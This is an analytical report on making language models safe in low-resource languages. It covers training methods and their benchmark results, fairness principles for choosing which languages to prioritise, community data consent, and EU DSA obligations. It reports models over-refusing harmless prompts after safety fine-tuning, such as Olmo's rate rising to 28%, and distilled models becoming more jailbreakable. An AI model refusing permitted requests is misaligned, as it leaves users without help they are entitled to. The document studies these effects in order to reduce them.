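| Model | Measure | Before | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
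| Apertus 8B | Unsafe answers | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| | Mathematics | 63.3% | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| | Mathematics | 84.0% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| | Over-refusal | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| | Mathematics | 83.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% |

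Fine-tuning produced most of the safety gain but made all three models refuse more harmless prompts. Preference training then reduced these refusals, though Olmo's rate remained seven times its original level. Safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in the training languages.

The true over-refusal rates may be lower than these. When native or fluent speakers checked a sample of prompts, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The 7 to 16 percentage point loss in mathematics is less open to doubt. The researchers suspect it was caused by the quality of the general examples they mixed in. If they are right, the loss is avoidable, but a developer using this method should test for it.

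### Using English as the standard

Two other methods make more use of what a model has already learned in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, short for Multilingual reward gaP Optimization, measured how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one:

g = (1/|y₊|) log π(y₊|x) − (1/|y₋|) log π(y₋|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reward gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. The model therefore found the safe answer nearly five times as likely per token in English, but only 4% more likely in Bengali. Languages with smaller gaps generally had more unsafe answers.

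MPO trains the model to reproduce the English gap in each target language. Its loss is

L = (βg_target − g_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖².

The first term is zero when the target language's gap, multiplied by the constant β, equals the English one. The second keeps the activations for English prompts, h, close to their original values, so that the model doesn't get worse in English. Direct preference optimisation keeps widening the gap between the answers in a pair, even if the translation is poor, whereas MPO stops when the gap reaches the English level. MPO copies the English standard even when it is weak, so it could do more harm than good for a model like Grok, which was least safe in English.

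Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English pairs into six languages, giving 700 pairs in total. On MultiJail, Llama's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.9% to 14.7% with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and to 6.0% with MPO. In Swahili, the rate fell from 37.8% to 37.1% with DPO and to 10.8% with MPO. Accuracy on exam questions in the six languages dropped by less than a percentage point, while accuracy in mathematics rose by more than four.

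Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, need preference pairs only in English, plus translations of the prompts. The model reads each prompt in several languages, and the researchers take one activation per language, pass it through a small extra layer and scale it to length 1. They put these lists of numbers side by side and compute the table's singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The first is largest when all the lists point in the same direction. The consistency loss is

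L_cons = −log [e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …)],

where τ is a constant. For two languages at right angles, s₁ and s₂ are both 1, and with τ = 1 the loss is 0.69. If the two are parallel, s₁ is 1.41, s₂ is 0 and the loss falls to 0.22. Bu and colleagues add a multiple of this to the ordinary preference loss, so the model learns to refuse in English and at the same time to represent the other languages more like English.

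They used 2,835 English pairs and translated the prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows harmless response rates for Qwen2.5 7B on 180 test prompts per language.

| Language | Before | English preference training | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Average of ten | 59.6% | 66.4% | 95.9% |

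These are the largest gains of any inexpensive method here, but Qwen lost some of its ability outside English. Its score on a multilingual exam fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, and to 45.9% with a stricter version of the training loss. Gemma 2 9B improved on the same exam, possibly because it was better at other languages to start with. Bu and colleagues tested the models on harmful prompts and exam questions, which don't measure over-refusal. If English training makes a model too cautious, the method could spread that caution to other languages by tying them more closely to English.

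Consistency is also the wrong goal where the right answer depends on local law or services, so a developer would do better to apply the loss to harms that are the same everywhere.

Bu and colleagues also ran MPO on their own data. In Swahili, Qwen's harmless response rate was only 4.4% on the 180 prompts, yet it gave unsafe answers to just 0.3% of those in MultiJail. The model probably wrote nonsense, which the MultiJail judge could mark as invalid but the other test's judge had to score for safety and helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as failures, so their rates for MPO aren't directly comparable with these.

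### Copying refusals from another model

A developer can also have a stronger model answer harmful prompts in many languages and train its own model on the answers, which requires no human labels. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. According to AI-Radar's *Knowledge Distillation and Multilingual LLM Safety*, the students were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, and the training set had about 28,000 prompts. Training made the students less safe, raising their failure rates on MultiJail by up to 16.6 percentage points.

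The researchers found three causes. Some of the teacher model's refusals were ambiguous and confused the student models. The students also acquired the teacher's weaknesses in exaggerated form, and they lost some of their earlier safety training when trained on the new answers. When the researchers removed the ambiguous examples, failures fell in two of the three models, but reasoning still got worse.

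RefusEU's refusals also came from another model, but they worked well. Krasnodębska and colleagues had checked them with two classifiers, and their student models had no remaining refusals to lose. The success of copying refusals therefore seems to depend heavily on what the developer filters out and on whether the student was already fairly safe.

Developers can also train a model on its own predictions. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give one copy of a model a harmful prompt in a language such as Bengali, together with the English version, and tell it to reason in English before answering in Bengali. A second copy sees only the Bengali prompt and learns to match the first copy's predictions token by token. The loss gives more weight to tokens where the first copy is confident and the second copy's predictions differ, which tend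 to be those that begin or express a refusal. The method requires translated prompts but no ready-made answers, and Qin and colleagues report that it beat the alternatives and also worked in languages outside the training set. It will achieve little in a language the model writes poorly, because the model supplies its own training signal.

### Extending the safety classifier instead

A developer can train a safety classifier for a new language without changing the main model, so this training can't reduce the main model's mathematical ability or fluency. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several such classifiers. For one of them, CultureGuard, models generated examples adapted to each culture, a classifier filtered them and native speakers checked the result. The dataset has 386,000 samples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. In languages other than English, a classifier trained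 on it did better than classifiers trained on translated English data, and it also worked in languages missing from its training data.

ConsistentGuard, a classifier that learns to reason in similar ways across languages, outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 samples.

LionGuard 2 is a moderation classifier for Singapore, where people often mix English with Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects in the informal speech known as Singlish. Its developers included categories of harm specific to the country and examples of mixed speech, and it beat commercial moderation services across 17 tests. Adding literally translated training data made it worse. Such translations lack the slang and switching between languages that the classifier has to handle.

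Translation can still help at a later stage. Bell and colleagues (2025), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that translating a message into English and then classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. The English classifier can draw on plentiful training data, and a rough translation may be enough to show that a message is abusive. This approach would be less reliable when the danger lies in a local name or phrase that the translation loses.

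### Where native data was still needed

Unsafe answers were hardest to reduce in Swahili in these experiments. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with standard methods on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The model answered 94.9% of MultiJail's Swahili prompts unsafely before this training, 96.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.9% after direct preference optimisation. Fine-tuning also raised the rate in Javanese from 19.7% to 35.9%, although it lowered the average over ten languages. After MPO training, which did include Swahili and Bengali, Llama still answered 10.8% of Swahili prompts and 12.4% of Bengali prompts unsafely, against 2.2% in English.

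Safety data in a language doesn't have to be written by people who speak it. Models wrote all the Slovak and Slovenian pairs in RefusEU, and training on them was enough to bring the 70B model's unsafe answers below 2%. This is less likely to work in Hausa or Wolof, which models write less well and where fewer tools can catch their mistakes. Meta decided to collect safety data for every language Llama 3 supported, and the RefusEU results for the larger model suggest this was sensible even for languages with plenty of text.

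The case for native speakers is strongest when the harm is local. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared prompts that differed only in whether they named something local or generic. Models failed about equally often on both versions, but fewer than half of the harmful requests that got an unsafe answer in either version got one in both. Of the failures that occurred in only one version, about 45% were in the local version. A developer that trained and tested only on translations would have missed those failures.

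Models supplied the local names too, and human raters gave them an average of 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit. But the raters covered only 11 languages, with one or two people for most of them. They also judged only what was on the list, so the score doesn't account for any local dangers the models left out.

Native speakers don't always have to write full preference pairs, the most laborious kind of data. For Singlish, Lim and colleagues (2025) combined supervised fine-tuning with a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this reduced toxic output by 99%.

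## What fairness between speakers requires

A developer that knows how much extra spending would improve safety in each language still has to decide which speakers' risk to reduce first. A project in a widely spoken language may prevent more harm, while one in a language with few speakers may help people who have far less protection. Philosophers have long argued over such choices, and a few researchers have applied their principles to language technology.

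### One project and three languages

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists speaker numbers for India's official languages, three of which appear in the table. The rates of unsafe answers are invented. Suppose that every speaker asks a model one risky question a year, and that a project that halves the rate in one language costs the same for any language.

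| | Hindi | Odia | Bodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers (millions) | 691.6 | 42.6 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe answers before the project | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Unsafe answers after it | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Unsafe answers prevented each year | 6.9 million | 2.1 million | 240,000 |

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total reduction in harm, would start with Hindi. If each further project halves the remaining rate, the first nine projects would go to Hindi and Odia, and the tenth to Bodo. Until then, Bodo speakers would face a 30% chance of an unsafe answer while the rate in Hindi fell below 0.1%.

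In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) described an alternative that he called the Priority View. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, even if that person is harder to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the view more exactly. Each person's lifetime well-being is transformed by a function that always rises, but more and more slowly, and the best outcome is the one with the highest sum of the results. If the function is the square root, raising someone from 9 to 10 adds 0.16 to the sum, while raising someone from 99 to 100 adds 0.05. The first benefit counts about three times as much, although both are one unit.

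The view doesn't specify how steep the function should be, and Parfit said that we must simply use our judgement. In the example, the developer should choose Odia over Hindi if preventing an unsafe answer counts at least 3.3 times as much for an Odia speaker as for a Hindi speaker. To choose Bodo over Hindi, it would have to count about 29 times as much for a Bodo speaker.

Fairness also depends on what "worse off" means. Parfit distinguished people whose lives as a whole are worse from people whose needs are more urgent. A Basque student in despair may have an urgent need and little protection, but will probably have a longer and richer life than a Hindi-speaking farm labourer. Parfit gave priority to people with worse lives, though he didn't think it absurd to put urgent needs first. A developer that looks only at rates of unsafe answers in effect puts urgent needs first, because it knows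 how well a model protects people but not how well their lives go.

Neither principle makes equality a goal in itself. Parfit pointed out that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that things get better in one way when the better off sink to everyone else's level. This levelling-down objection applies to the safety gap. The gap is useful for finding neglected languages, but a developer that aimed only to close it could do so by causing harm. For example, it could close the gap between English and Bodo by making its model less safe in English, which would help nobody who speaks Bodo.

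### The worst-protected language first

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society's main institutions should allow social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Choudhury and Deshpande adapted this principle in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (2021) to the choice between models that do better in different languages. They found that researchers usually picked the model with the highest average accuracy and seldom gave a reason. A follower of Rawls would pick the model whose lowest score across languages is highest. If two models tie, the second-lowest scores decide, and so on.

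The two rules can lead to different choices. In one test of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, the model XLM-R had a slightly higher average score across languages than the model MMTE (72.6% against 72.3%), but its lowest score in any language was 15.9%, against 43.1% for MMTE. The choice of rule also affects which language to train in. In an experiment on logical inference, training in Spanish, Greek or Turkish alone gave the best average accuracy across languages, but training in Swahili alone gave the best accuracy in the lowest-scoring language.

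In the example of the three Indian languages, a developer following this rule would spend its first two projects on Bodo and the third on Odia, and would not reach Hindi until the eighth. Each year of delay would allow 6.9 million unsafe answers in Hindi that one project could have prevented. With thousands of languages instead of three, a developer could spend its whole budget on tiny improvements in the language where progress is hardest.

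The rule makes more sense for misuse. Choudhury and Deshpande show that the model with the highest minimum is also the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how much weight each language should get. A model's weighted average score is lowest when all the weight falls on its worst language, so a high minimum guards against every set of weights. A fraudster who switches to the least protected language puts all the weight there on purpose. A developer worried about misuse therefore has reason to raise the lowest score even if it doesn't care about fairness.

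### A minimum standard

A developer could instead promise speakers of every language a minimum standard of safety, such as no more than 5% unsafe answers. Hindi already meets that standard, Odia would need one project to reach it, and Bodo would need three. This avoids making Bodo speakers wait a long time or working endlessly on whichever language is least safe. The standard would also have to limit refusals of harmless requests.

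Someone still has to choose the number, and 4% would be as easy to defend as 5%. The standard also doesn't determine which speakers to help first when the developer can't afford to help them all. With three projects, the developer could bring 1.6 million Bodo speakers up to the standard, or it could do the same for 42.6 million Odia speakers and leave Bodo at 7.5%. Meta's thresholds for Llama 3.1 were a standard of this kind, but they applied only to the languages the company had chosen to support, so they guaranteed nothing to speakers of other languages.

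### Protection for those who pay

Some philosophers would reject the question. Parfit cites Robert Nozick, who held that most goods are not up for distribution because particular people already have claims to them. On that view, a company's safety budget belongs to the company, and customers who pay for testing in German are entitled to that testing. This would give moral support to the spending that private incentives already encourage.

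The argument is more convincing for benefits than for harms. A customer who pays more can fairly expect a faster model, but a company has no right to endanger people because they paid nothing. The victim of a scam written with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot.

A related principle is that people should get what their efforts deserve. In Choudhury and Deshpande's version, models may do better in a language because people have worked harder to build data for it, but not because of luck. For example, a model trained on English does better in Dutch than in Japanese because Dutch resembles English, which Dutch speakers did nothing to earn. But speakers seldom control how much work others put into their language. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, found that the economic output of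 a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. Rewarding past work would therefore mostly favor languages whose users were already wealthy.

### Weighting languages by their speakers

Blasi and colleagues also proposed a measure that covers a range of positions between counting people and counting languages. The weight of language l is

d_l = n_l^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages),

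where n is the number of speakers and τ is a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, weight is proportional to speakers. At τ = 0, every language has the same weight. The overall score is

M = sum of d_l × u_l,

where u_l is how well the technology works in the language, as a share of the best possible performance. (Here u measures success, whereas in the earlier formula for harm it stood for the rate of unsafe answers.) With the harmless response rate as u, the example gives these results.

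| | Hindi | Odia | Bodo | Score M before any project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at τ = 1 | 94.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 97.5% |
| Weight at τ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 19.1% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| Weight at τ = 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 86.0% |
| Points added to M by one project, τ = 1 | **0.94** | 0.29 | 0.03 | |
| The same, τ = 0.5 | 0.77 | **0.96** | 0.56 | |
| The same, τ = 0 | 0.33 | 1.67 | **5.00** | |

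Each power puts a different language first. Blasi and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data on tasks such as translation and question answering. Weighting languages by their number of speakers ranked Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top. A balance between that and equal weights moved up large but badly served languages, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yorùbá. Moving further towards equal weights raised small languages, such as North Sámi and Warlpiri.

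A middle value of τ is a compromise that is hard to justify in terms of individual speakers. At τ = 0.5, one Bodo speaker counts as much as 21 Hindi speakers, purely because Bodo has fewer speakers. An Icelander would count about twice as much as a Bodo speaker, although Iceland is one of the richest countries. The exponent favours small groups, who are often not the badly off people the Priority View favours.

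Any power below 1 also makes the result depend on where linguists draw the boundaries between languages. If they divided Hindi into two languages of equal size, its speakers' combined weight before normalising would rise by 41% at τ = 0.5, even though the speakers' situation hadn't changed. *GlobalBench* (2023), a project that tracks progress in language technology with the same kind of measure, acknowledges that such boundaries are nebulous. Only τ = 1 avoids the problem. Khanuja and colleagues chose that value because they wanted to measure the benefit to all speakers.

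### Bilingual speakers, missing users and weak models

The principles are harder to apply when the number of speakers is a poor guide to the number of people at risk.

| Principle | Small language whose speakers also use a well-protected one | Large language with few AI users because service is poor | Language in which the model is too weak to help with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total reduction | Low priority if most people switch | High only if future users count | Low for misuse, uncertain for bad advice |
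| Extra weight for the worst off | High only for poor people who can't switch | High if the speakers are poor | High, but better language ability may help more |
| Worst-protected first | High if languages count, low if people do | High if its unsafe rate is the worst | None if nonsense passes as safe |
| Minimum standard | Applies in full | Applies before use grows | Met only on paper |
| Payment or use | Low | Low | Almost none |

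Nearly all Basque speakers also speak Spanish or French. If 90% of the 750,000 Basque speakers would use one of those for anything serious, only 75,000 depend on safety in Basque. Speaker counts rarely allow for this. *GlobalBench* counts only first-language speakers. *MuBench* (2025) estimates that the 61 languages it tests cover over 60% of the world's population by native speakers, and more than 99% with second-language speakers included. Totals that include second-language speakers can count bilingual people twice. The 23 languages that Khanuja and colleagues list for India add up to 1.57 billion speakers, but the country's 2011 census counted 1.21 billion people.

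Choudhury and Deshpande distinguish between treating a language as an entity with its own claim and treating it as standing for a group of people. Basque deserves protection on the first view whatever other languages its speakers know, while the second view asks only that those speakers be safe. The second view suits safety better because the harm falls on people. But telling Basque speakers to use Spanish has drawbacks. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) warns that AI could speed up the shift from smaller languages to English. That is a good reason to support Basque, although a developer might do more for its survival with a good speech recogniser than with 5,000 safety labels. Someone in distress may also fall back on a first language, so a developer should find out which language people choose specifically for risky questions.

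Urdu presents the opposite problem. It has 78 million native speakers and German has 76 million, but *MuBench* reports that German's share of web text is 130 times as large. If models work badly in Urdu, fewer people will use them, and a developer that weights languages by use will conclude that Urdu matters little. Misra, Zamir and colleagues estimated in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* that countries where low-resource languages dominate had about 20% fewer AI users than expected, after allowing for income and other differences. If poor service explains that whole gap, a developer could correct for it by multiplying these languages' weights by 1.25.

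That correction is small compared with the nearly 50-fold difference in ChatGPT visits between internet users in rich and poor countries. The bigger flaw in weighting by current use is that use will grow. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found "substantial latent demand" among people in lower-income countries who already have internet access. A developer that expects its safety data to last three years should weight languages by the users it expects over that period.

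A model that handles a language poorly may give few unsafe answers only because it can't answer usefully, as happened with Aya 101 in Yorùbá. A developer that always prioritizes the language with the worst safety score would then overlook people who get no useful help from the model. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend looking closely at languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any principle, and leaving them out if the test is unreliable. A developer that leaves a language out of a safety comparison should test it in another way. It can postpone work on misuse until the model improves in that language, but it should check now whether the model gives dangerous advice to someone who asks about a sick child.

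### Releasing a model or withholding it

A developer could also refuse to offer its model in languages it hasn't tested. This would leave speakers of those languages where they were, whereas by releasing the model untested, the developer would cause any harm that followed.

But leaving people's situation unchanged can also be bad for them. The World Bank observes that AI is often least accurate in places where information is hard to get, which is where it could matter most. A patient who lives a day's journey from a doctor has the most to gain from a health chatbot but is also the least likely to have someone who can correct its mistakes.

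Which harm is greater depends on the numbers. In the earlier example of a million Hausa users, an unsafe rate of 7% and an average harm of $10 come to $700,000 a year, or 70 cents per user. Withholding the model would reduce total harm only if its other uses were worth less than 70 cents a year to each user, which seems unlikely. But if the average harm were $1,000, those uses would have to be worth $70 a year to each user to offset the harm. A few people also bear most of the harm, which the total doesn't show, and on the Priority View their losses may count for more.

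A developer could also choose something between the two, such as letting the model answer ordinary questions but responding to messages about suicide or medicine with text that Hausa speakers have written in advance. This works only if software can recognise such messages in Hausa.

The case for withholding a model is stronger when the danger is misuse, because the people harmed would get none of the benefit. It is weakest when a developer would withhold the model from everyone until all languages are equally safe, which would be levelling down unless the model were also too dangerous in English.

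Some researchers oppose withholding a model for reasons unrelated to speakers. In the slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022), of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, quotes a researcher who dismissed holding back a dangerous model as "not a research mindset". Curiosity may be a good reason to give researchers access, but it doesn't justify exposing patients in Kano to an untested model.

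### Whose idea of harm

Spending more on safety training in a neglected language may spread the developer's values as well as protect the language's speakers. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of English and Chinese prompts, argues that alignment should not reduce diverse users to one dominant worldview. It also warns against using language as a proxy for country, since users may then get confident guidance that doesn't apply where they live. A Hausa-speaking widow in Niger who asks about her inheritance needs to know Niger's law, but a model trained by raters in Kano, Nigeria, may give her Nigerian law.

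*Beyond Good Intentions* (2026) criticises researchers who present technical work on neglected languages as a moral rescue, because their papers promise social change that their evidence can't support. It parodies them by announcing a benchmark that will secure a meaningful place for English in the future of AI. A developer that translated 300 prompts into Bodo and claimed to have delivered linguistic justice would deserve the same criticism.

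Some speakers' representatives are asking for more involvement, so leaving a language alone is not the obvious remedy. The Sámi Parliament, in a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, wants Sámi people included in a national AI initiative in Norway so that new language models reflect their realities and benefit their communities.

Much of the disagreement also concerns a few topics. People in Kano and California both want a chatbot to refuse to help with bank fraud. They may disagree about alcohol, religion or sex, and on those topics a developer can let local people write the policy. But speakers of a language disagree among themselves too. The Filipino prompt about denying the Badjao an education came from prejudice within the Philippines, and a panel drawn only from the majority might not consider it harmful. Local raters should therefore include members of the groups most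 at risk.

### Communities that refuse to share data

Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It refused when technology companies tried to buy the rights to its data. Peter-Lucas Jones, now its chief executive, said that the authorities had beaten the language out of his people's grandparents and "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service" (Gazibara, in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*).

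According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people have contributed with full consent, including about 1,000 hours of recordings. The contributors keep ownership, and the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. The article quotes a Māori speaker who calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to the group. A developer that signs contracts with three Māori raters would have their individual consent, but not necessarily the community's.

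Refusing to provide data gives a community less control than it seems to. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori from the web. That is more than Te Hiku's archive holds. In *EMRIP19*, a July 2026 statement to a UN expert body, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus said that others were already scraping Indigenous languages and oral histories without free, prior and informed consent. If a community then declines to provide safety data, it may end up with a model that speaks its language fluently but has had no safety training in it.

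This doesn't oblige the community to hand over its data, since the developer created the problem by taking the text. Safety data can also be more sensitive than ordinary text. For example, writing a prompt about the dangerous preparation of a traditional medicine requires revealing how people prepare it. But a refusal can also affect other speakers who may want a safer chatbot, and a leader's refusal doesn't prove that they agree.

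Indigenous organisations don't all reject AI. The NSW Aboriginal Land Council, in its *EMRIP Intervention Agenda Item 8* (2026), warned of a new digital colonialism but saw "extraordinary opportunities", including help with reviving languages. First Peoples' Cultural Council's *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026) sets out the risks of AI tools that companies market to communities, so that communities can decide whether to engage. The United Nations (2026) gives the example of First Languages AI Reality, a project at the Canadian institute Mila in which First Nations members lead work on voice technology for their own languages.

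A community could control safety testing in a similar way. It could write the prompts, keep them private, run them on the developer's model at the developer's expense, and report only how often each kind of harm occurred. The developer would learn where its safeguards fail but couldn't train on the prompts, so the test would stay useful for longer. If the results were bad, the community could decide whether to license some examples for training, and on what terms.

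No community can reasonably veto protection against misuse, because the victims may live anywhere. A developer can respect a community's refusal to share data and still run an English classifier on translated messages, since that requires no new data from the community. However, the translation software may have been trained on text in that language that nobody agreed to share.

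## What laws and public commitments require

A developer can adopt any principle of fairness or none, but it has to obey the law wherever it offers its model. Some laws that mention language concern documents or staff, others concern risk assessments, and only a few concern what a model answers. Several examples in the table come from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines.

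| What the rule demands | Example | Languages | Test of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Terms of service under the DSA | Official languages of the countries served | None |
| Staff figures | Moderator counts under the DSA | Official languages of the member states | None |
| Risk assessment | Systemic risks under the DSA | Any that affect a risk | At the company's discretion |
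| Tests of behaviour | EU AI Act, for the most capable models | None named | Compulsory |
| Tests of behaviour | China's security requirements for generative AI | None named for the test | Compulsory in practice |
| Tests of behaviour | New Delhi commitments | The company's choice | Voluntary |

### Documents and staff

Translating documents is the easiest duty to meet. The DSA's strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 14 requires them to publish their terms in the official languages of every member state they serve. India's data protection law of 2023 requires companies to let people read requests for consent in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. Companies can satisfy either rule by translating a few thousand words, but this doesn't show how a chatbot will answer questions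 in those languages.

Article 42 of the DSA (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 42 DSA*) also requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states, what linguistic expertise those moderators have, and how accurate automated moderation is in each language. AI developers publish nothing comparable about their raters or safety classifiers.

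The table gives some of the moderator counts from reports published around the start of 2025. INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate, collected the counts in its *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*. The speaker numbers are rough worldwide totals.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.5 | 1 | None listed | None listed |
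| Estonian | 1.1 | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Latvian | 1.5 | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Czech | 10 | 63 | 53 | 26 |
| German | 76 | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Spanish | 500 | 3,110 | 531 | 543 |

Small official languages have fairly high numbers of moderators per speaker. TikTok had about 15 per million speakers of Estonian and Latvian, but only seven per million speakers of German. But keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so Meta's only reviewer for Maltese must leave most of the week uncovered. Many of Meta's Spanish reviewers probably work on posts from Latin America.

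None of the three companies listed anyone for Irish. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that TikTok had claimed to cover at least one official language of each member state, although it had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. The claim can still be true, because English is also an official language of Malta and Ireland.

Article 42 does not set a minimum number of moderators. TikTok had 3,738 for the EU in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The disclosure duty works mainly by embarrassing companies. In 2023 it allowed Dutch News to report that X, formerly Twitter, had one Dutch speaker among its 2,294 moderators (*X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team*). If a similar duty had applied in Myanmar in 2015, Facebook would have had to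 disclose that only two of its reviewers spoke Burmese.

The number of moderators for a language means little without the number of posts they have to check, but the DSA does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate, as *Trading nuance for scale* points out. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* therefore estimates how much content is in each language, using 375 million tweets and about 26,000 YouTube videos. It found that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian had 78 times as many posts, according to The Media Leader. Spanish and Arabic each had 7% as many moderators per post as English. YouTube, by contrast, gave most of the languages it covered more moderators per video than it gave English.

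### Maltese, Arabic and Hausa

Official status is easy to apply as a criterion because it is rarely disputed, but it is a poor guide to which speakers need protection. Most Maltese speakers also know English. *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic* (Haj Taleb, 2026) estimates that about five million people in the EU speak Arabic. Some recent arrivals among them speak no European language, but platforms have to report on Maltese and not on Arabic. Catalan has around nine million speakers and official status in parts of Spain, but none of the three companies listed it. India's list of 22 languages includes Bodo, with 1.6 million speakers, but not Bhojpuri, which 50 million people named as their mother tongue in the 2011 census.

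The criterion would work even less well in much of Africa. Nigeria's only official language at the federal level is English, so a Nigerian law that copied the EU's wording would require nothing in Hausa. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy (2024) encourages work on African languages but does not bind developers.

Suppose the EU required safety tests and training in every official language, and that each new language cost the $39,000 estimated earlier for Hausa. Maltese would then cost about 8 cents per speaker, compared with less than 1 cent per speaker for Arabic in the EU. A company that considered only its revenue would probably fund neither. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, or about $3 billion at OpenAI's recent rate of revenue. If skipping Maltese carried more than about a one in 77,000 chance of that fine, the expected fine would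 exceed the cost of the work. Arabic, which is not an official EU language, would gain nothing, and might lose funding if the company paid for Maltese from a fixed safety budget.

Covering the EU's 23 official languages other than English would cost about $900,000 in total, which is little for a large developer but could be too much for a small one. The Digital Services Act limits its heaviest duties to very large services partly for this reason.

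Haj Taleb proposes that very large services should also meet some of the DSA's duties in any language whose use in the EU passes a threshold, starting with Arabic. They would have to assess risks in Arabic, report on Arabic-speaking staff and accuracy, and explain their decisions in Arabic. Turkish, Ukrainian, Urdu, Chinese and Russian could follow. A threshold alone would exclude Maltese, so it makes sense as an addition to official status rather than a replacement.

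A threshold also requires a reliable count of users, which platforms have struggled to provide even by country. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). And if people avoid a service because it works badly in their language, that language may never reach the threshold.

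### Risk assessment and ChatGPT

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to minors and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. The assessment "shall take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects", in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022). This requirement does not depend on a language's official status, so a service whose users write in Arabic should consider Arabic, whether or not it has to count its Arabic-speaking staff.

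On August 31, 2026, the European Commission extended this duty to ChatGPT by designating it as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The law already covered some other AI tools, including the AI summaries in Google Search and the chatbot Grok on X, because they belong to designated services.

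It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If the Commission rejects this argument, the assessment could leave out some of the cases where a language gap matters most, such as when a teenager in Valletta writes to ChatGPT in Maltese about suicide and the model answers without searching the web.

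ChatGPT's classification as a search engine also limits what OpenAI has to disclose. The paragraph of Article 42 on moderators and accuracy by language mentions only platforms, although Haj Taleb describes it as covering search engines too. OpenAI must consider languages in its risk assessment, but it does not have to publish figures for any of them.

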